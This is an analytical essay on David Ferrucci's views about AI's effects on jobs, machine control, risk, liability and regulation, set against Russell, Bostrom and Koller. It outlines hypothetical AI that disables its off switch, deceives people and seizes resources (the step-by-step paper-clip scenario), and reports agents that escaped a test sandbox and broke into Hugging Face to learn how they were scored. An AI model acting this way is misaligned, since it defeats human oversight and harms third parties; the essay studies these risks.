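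In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, including programming, teaching and journalism. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent. They surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2023 and again in 2024, linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared workers who had adopted chatbots, or whose employers encouraged their use, with other workers. Users reported saving only about 3 percent of their working time.

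Both findings can be true, because an employer who stops hiring beginners may leave the pay and hours of existing staff unchanged, and the Danish study mainly measured people who already had jobs. Neither is much reason for comfort or alarm about 2026, since the data in both come from a time when AI agents could finish very few of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. According to the Carnegie Endowment, people who fear large job losses worry about AI that replaces tasks end to end, and about competition from new companies built around AI forcing older ones to lay off staff. It recommends better data, trials of applied training and wage insurance, which typically tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a worse-paid job. These measures would help with the painful transition that Ferrucci expected, whichever side is right about the total number of jobs.

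### Cheaper code and the demand for programmers

Ferrucci has since made a more specific argument for optimism. On the Unqork podcast in March 2026, he conceded that AI threatened the junior coder "in some sense", but said that as coding becomes cheaper, people will want more of it. He was invoking the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons. Newport explains in *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox* that Jevons correctly predicted that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use, because people would find more uses for steam power.

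Newport applies the idea to a programmer who can now do the work of five. Companies might dismiss four-fifths of their programmers, or the lower price of software might create enough new demand to keep them busy. The outcome depends on how much demand grows: if people want ten times as much software, companies will need twice as many programmers, but if they want only twice as much, companies will need two-fifths as many. Demand for software has grown enormously before, so the optimistic case is plausible, but the paradox does not guarantee it.

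Another difficulty is that better engines still needed coal, whereas a company that wants more code may get it from an AI agent without hiring another programmer. Ferrucci's answer is that the bottleneck moves to the architects. He compared programmers to people who have swapped golf carts for Formula One cars, with the same few architects trying to direct the traffic. Somebody has to decide how the pieces of a large system fit together and answer for the result. On a later episode of the Unqork podcast, he said he did not think this need for human judgment and accountability would go away.

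Ferrucci may well be right about the architects, but they are few and senior, and most of them learned by doing the junior work that AI now does cheaply. If companies stop paying beginners to write code, they will need another way to train the people whose judgment he is counting on.

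## Dangers from machine control and machine goals, and what to regulate

When Ford asked about the risks of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, Ferrucci first raised a different danger (p. 417). He saw cause for concern "anytime you give a machine leverage", by which he meant control over something that magnifies the effect of an error or an attack. His examples were the electrical grid, weapon systems and a network of driverless cars.

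### Leverage without intelligence

A fault that switches off the heating makes one house cold if it is in a single thermostat, but a million houses cold on the same night if it is in software that runs a million thermostats. Someone who breaks into that software controls all the thermostats. Ferrucci said the problem had nothing specifically to do with AI, and that designers of such systems simply had to plan for errors and cybersecurity.

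Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave Ford a real example (p. 64). In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs, some of them fairly simple, erased more than a trillion dollars in share value within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss the same day, but a blackout or a missile launch would be much harder to reverse.

Leverage also magnifies what a machine's owner intends. An attack with ten million remotely piloted drones would need ten million pilots, but Russell pointed out that five people in a control room could launch ten million drones that choose their own targets (p. 59). An enemy who had secretly compromised those weapons could turn them on their owners once a war began (p. 60).

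Keeping a person formally in charge of a weapon is an empty safeguard if the machine makes every decision that matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a 19-year-old in Virginia whose job is to press a red button whenever the word "Fire" appears on a screen (p. 107).

### The dispute over machine goals

Ferrucci was less concerned that a machine might develop its own goals and destroy humanity to achieve them. He thought machines had little incentive to do so, and said, "You'd have to program the computer to do something like that" (p. 417).

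Bostrom didn't expect machines to hate people or suddenly rebel either; he feared a system that would very competently pursue a goal people had specified badly (pp. 98–100). He thought an advanced system would normally keep its goal, because it would judge any change by that goal. A chess program that aims to win, for example, would reject a plan to start aiming for draws, because it would then win fewer games.

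His argument depends on instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve its assigned goal. Russell's example is a machine whose only objective is to fetch the coffee (pp. 64–65). It can't do that if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently intelligent machine has a reason to disable its off switch, even without any fear of death.

Bostrom's best-known example is a system that makes paper clips, which he called a cartoon standing for many possible failures (p. 99). With some details filled in, it goes like this:

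1. A factory owner installs an AI and tells it to make as many paper clips as possible. Output rises, so the owner pays for upgrades.
2. The improved system can reason about the world outside the factory. It works out that output depends on steel, electricity and its own continued operation.
3. It now has a reason to obtain more steel and electricity, and to stop the owner from switching it off or changing its goal. Nobody assigned it these aims.
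4. It uses the access it has, perhaps a purchasing account and an internet connection, to get more. It might hire contractors, deceive people or find a flaw in a power company's software.
5. Its goal has no upper limit, so it goes on converting things into paper clips, including things that people need to live.

Ferrucci's response, which he called simple, was "why would you do that?" Nobody gives a paper-clip machine leverage over the grid, he said, so the answer is thoughtful and secure design. He disputed that the machine would be in a position to carry out a harmful plan, but not that a harmless goal could lead to one. But in Bostrom's story, the system gains control of the grid by using small permissions that seemed safe.

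The two sides therefore disagree about whether people can confine a machine that is better at finding ways out than people are at closing them. Russell had heard other researchers say that people could always switch the machine off. He compared this to saying that you can easily beat AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, by just putting the pieces in the right places (p. 62).

Ferrucci's side has a good reply. Daphne Koller, a machine-learning researcher, told Ford that general AI would not just appear one day, because years or decades of engineering would follow the breakthrough (p. 400). If she is right, the owners of the paper-clip system could test each upgrade and would see small failures before a large one. Bostrom's story also requires a system that pursues one goal relentlessly and far outclasses its guards, and nobody had built anything like that by 2018.

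Ferrucci's remark about programming is weaker. It fits the hand-written systems he trained on, where someone could find a harmful rule. The developers of a neural network choose its data and rewards, but training produces behavior that nobody wrote. Ferrucci himself complained that people could not explain a network's answers, and if they can't do that, they can't be sure what goals it has learned.

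### Russell's remedy

Russell proposed that a machine should try to help people achieve their objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are (pp. 64–65). If a person reaches for the off switch, the machine then has evidence that it was about to do something the person would dislike, and so has a reason to let the person switch it off.

He told Ford that this could be put into mathematics, and a simple version shows the idea. Let *U* be the value to a person of something the machine plans to do, with doing nothing worth zero. A machine that acts alone can expect the better of E[*U*] and zero. If it leaves the switch working, and the person stops only harmful plans, it can expect E[max(*U*, 0)]. Its incentive to leave the switch alone is the difference:

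E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Suppose the machine estimates a 60 percent chance that its plan is worth 10 and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Letting the person decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the machine does better by 4 if it leaves the switch alone. If it becomes certain that the plan is worth 10, both options are worth 10 and it no longer has an incentive to leave the switch alone.

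The result assumes that the person recognizes a bad plan and reacts in time, which is hard when the machine is much faster. Still, it is thoughtful design of the kind Ferrucci wanted. Ferrucci would limit what a machine controls, and Russell would also change its goals.

### Why people might hand over control

Ferrucci still held his view of the grid in 2026. In the first episode of Unqork's *Architecting the AI Enterprise*, released on March 25 that year, he raised the fear that AI might take down the electrical grid and answered, "don't give it control over the electrical grid." But earlier in the episode he had said that AI agents were threatening to run entire enterprises, although nobody could state the probability that they would work. He added, "And yet we're doing it," which is a fair answer to the question he had put to Bostrom.

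As a remedy, he suggested that a company use a language model to explore a problem quickly, then turn the chosen solution into a conventional program that does the same thing every time. An insurer, for instance, could have a model draft rules for paying claims, then test the rules and run them without the model. Before letting anything act, Ferrucci would ask what harm a mistake could do and whether someone might die. The remedy is good advice wherever people can write the rules in advance. It helps less in a job like defending a network against new attacks, where an AI agent is useful because it is free to respond.

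Competition gives people another reason to hand over control. Ford asked whether China's larger population and data supply and weaker privacy concerns gave it an advantage (p. 419). Ferrucci saw "a bit of an arms race", because AI would affect productivity, national security and consumer markets. He wanted the United States to attract talent and invest in a broad range of AI techniques. He had a commercial interest in that advice, as the founder of a company selling an alternative to the dominant technique. He admitted that it would be hard to stay competitive while thinking carefully about controls.

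If one country's air defenses fire within a second and another's wait a minute for an officer's approval, the slower country will be under pressure to drop the approval requirement. Both governments could end up dropping it even if each would prefer that both keep it. Bostrom similarly said that whoever spent the least effort on safety would win the race to build superintelligence (p. 113). He wanted the leader to be able to pause for six months or even a couple of years to check its systems.

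Russell thought commercial incentives would push the other way (p. 66). If a household robot cooked the family cat for dinner because it did not understand the cat's sentimental value, nobody would buy another. This incentive works when the customer suffers the harm, but a buyer has much less reason to avoid a product that mostly endangers strangers.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a report for the evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without authorization and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

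This looks much like the paper-clip story before its ending. The agents had an ordinary goal, to pass a test, and sought unauthorized access to other people's computers to achieve it. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described "dangerous actions that no human directed". Nobody had to program the agents to attack, because people had unintentionally shaped the behavior through training. The company found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

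Ferrucci can reply that this was careless design. OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's response includes stricter isolation and closer monitoring, much as he would advise. The agents were also far from Bostrom's superintelligence. They interfered with one another, and their work did not improve their scores.

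The incident is still stronger evidence against Ferrucci's reply than for it. He assumed that people decide what a machine controls, but here the machines took control that people had tried to deny them. It is much weaker evidence about whether a future system could escape every safeguard.

### Liability for what machines do

Ferrucci thought governments would need to settle who is liable when machines make decisions that affect people's lives (pp. 417–418). Koller told Ford that governments should not regulate a technology they understand so poorly (p. 401). Ferrucci also saw this ignorance as a problem, but concluded that the world needed more knowledgeable leaders to set policy, and joked that this might require AI (p. 420).

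American courts are now considering the question. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta argues that the company misled people about safety and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or obstructs the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to make changes and give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

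According to Boone, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. Florida's suit also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses him and the company of ignoring safety warnings. These cases may establish that a developer is legally responsible for what its system does, even when nobody told it to do it. They may not decide how to divide the blame between a model's developer and a hospital or bank that uses it, which is closer to Ferrucci's question.

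The European Union has gone further by adopting a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product will not have to prove that the maker was negligent. The directive covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would also treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for harm caused by defective ones.

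### What people are owed as an explanation

Ferrucci also asked whether people affected by a machine's decision are entitled to an explanation they can understand (p. 418). He noted that doctors sometimes recommend a treatment because it works 90 percent of the time, and wondered whether a patient should be satisfied with that or could ask for reasons specific to their own case.

An average can hide differences between groups of patients. Suppose a treatment works for all 80 patients without kidney disease but only 10 of the 20 with it. A doctor who tells a kidney patient that the treatment works 90 percent of the time is giving a true figure for the whole group, but that patient's chance is 50 percent. A patient who knows the advice depends on kidney function can also object if their kidney test is out of date.

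Sometimes, though, nobody knows why a treatment fails for one patient in ten, and an honest doctor can offer only the average. Ferrucci acknowledged this on the Unqork podcast, where he said health care is probabilistic even though people don't think of it that way. A rule that always required a reason specific to the patient would encourage doctors and machines to make one up. The reasons language models give already don't always match how they reached their answers.

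The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a partial right to an explanation, entitling them to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted that right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check, and the court held that she was entitled to a clear account of how the system had used her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh the two interests.

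That regulation mainly covers decisions that a machine makes by itself. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the idea to some decisions that people make with a machine's help, in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits. The person affected can ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. Ferrucci's patient may not be covered by either law, because the doctor makes the final decision and Article 86 does not generally apply to AI that the law regulates as a medical device. The patient would then have to rely on the doctor's ordinary duty to explain a treatment.

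### Standards for powerful systems, and rules to protect jobs

Ferrucci wanted criteria for designing systems with "dramatic leverage" and controls on deploying them, without slowing the technology down (p. 418). The AI Act comes close to this. It classes AI systems as high-risk when they are safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and requires risk management, cybersecurity and human oversight for them. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, including for the categories on which Article 86 depends.

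Some of the best-known proposals in the US Congress focus on the most capable models. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a license to develop such models. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to take part in a government testing program before releasing these models.

Limits on what machines may control and laws about advanced models address different dangers. The limits would cover a simple program that runs a power grid, which a law about advanced models would not. But they would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not put those agents in charge of anything important. A government that takes both Ferrucci and Bostrom seriously needs both kinds of rules.

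Ferrucci was most hesitant about laws that would keep machines out of certain jobs, which he called "a little dicey" (p. 418). He favored helping people through the transition but did not want to hold back society's progress. California's legislature passed bills of this kind in 2023 and 2024, which would have required a human operator in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Supporters of such bills usually argue for safety as well as jobs, and Ferrucci's concern about leverage is a better argument for the bills than protecting employment. An operator may be worth having if a truck isn't safe without one, whatever happens to employment, but if the truck is safe, the operator's wage is a costly way to support one worker.

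### Optimism and "existential risk"

When Ford asked whether he was optimistic despite all this, Ferrucci replied, "Ultimately, I'm an optimist" (p. 420). He thought AI would greatly enhance people's creativity and standard of living, but he spent most of his answer on curiosity. People search space for other intelligences, he said, while one is growing right next to them, and building it is a way to learn how their own minds work. He called this humanity's destiny. His curiosity explains why he finds the work irresistible, but it isn't a reason to expect a good outcome.

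He then said, "There is this existential risk", by which he meant a threat to people's sense of who they are once machines can do each task better. Bostrom uses the term for things that could permanently destroy human civilization (pp. 103–104). Ferrucci wondered whether people would fall back on empathy, emotion, understanding or something more spiritual, and said he didn't know. Understanding is an odd thing for him to suggest, since he had founded a company to give it to machines.
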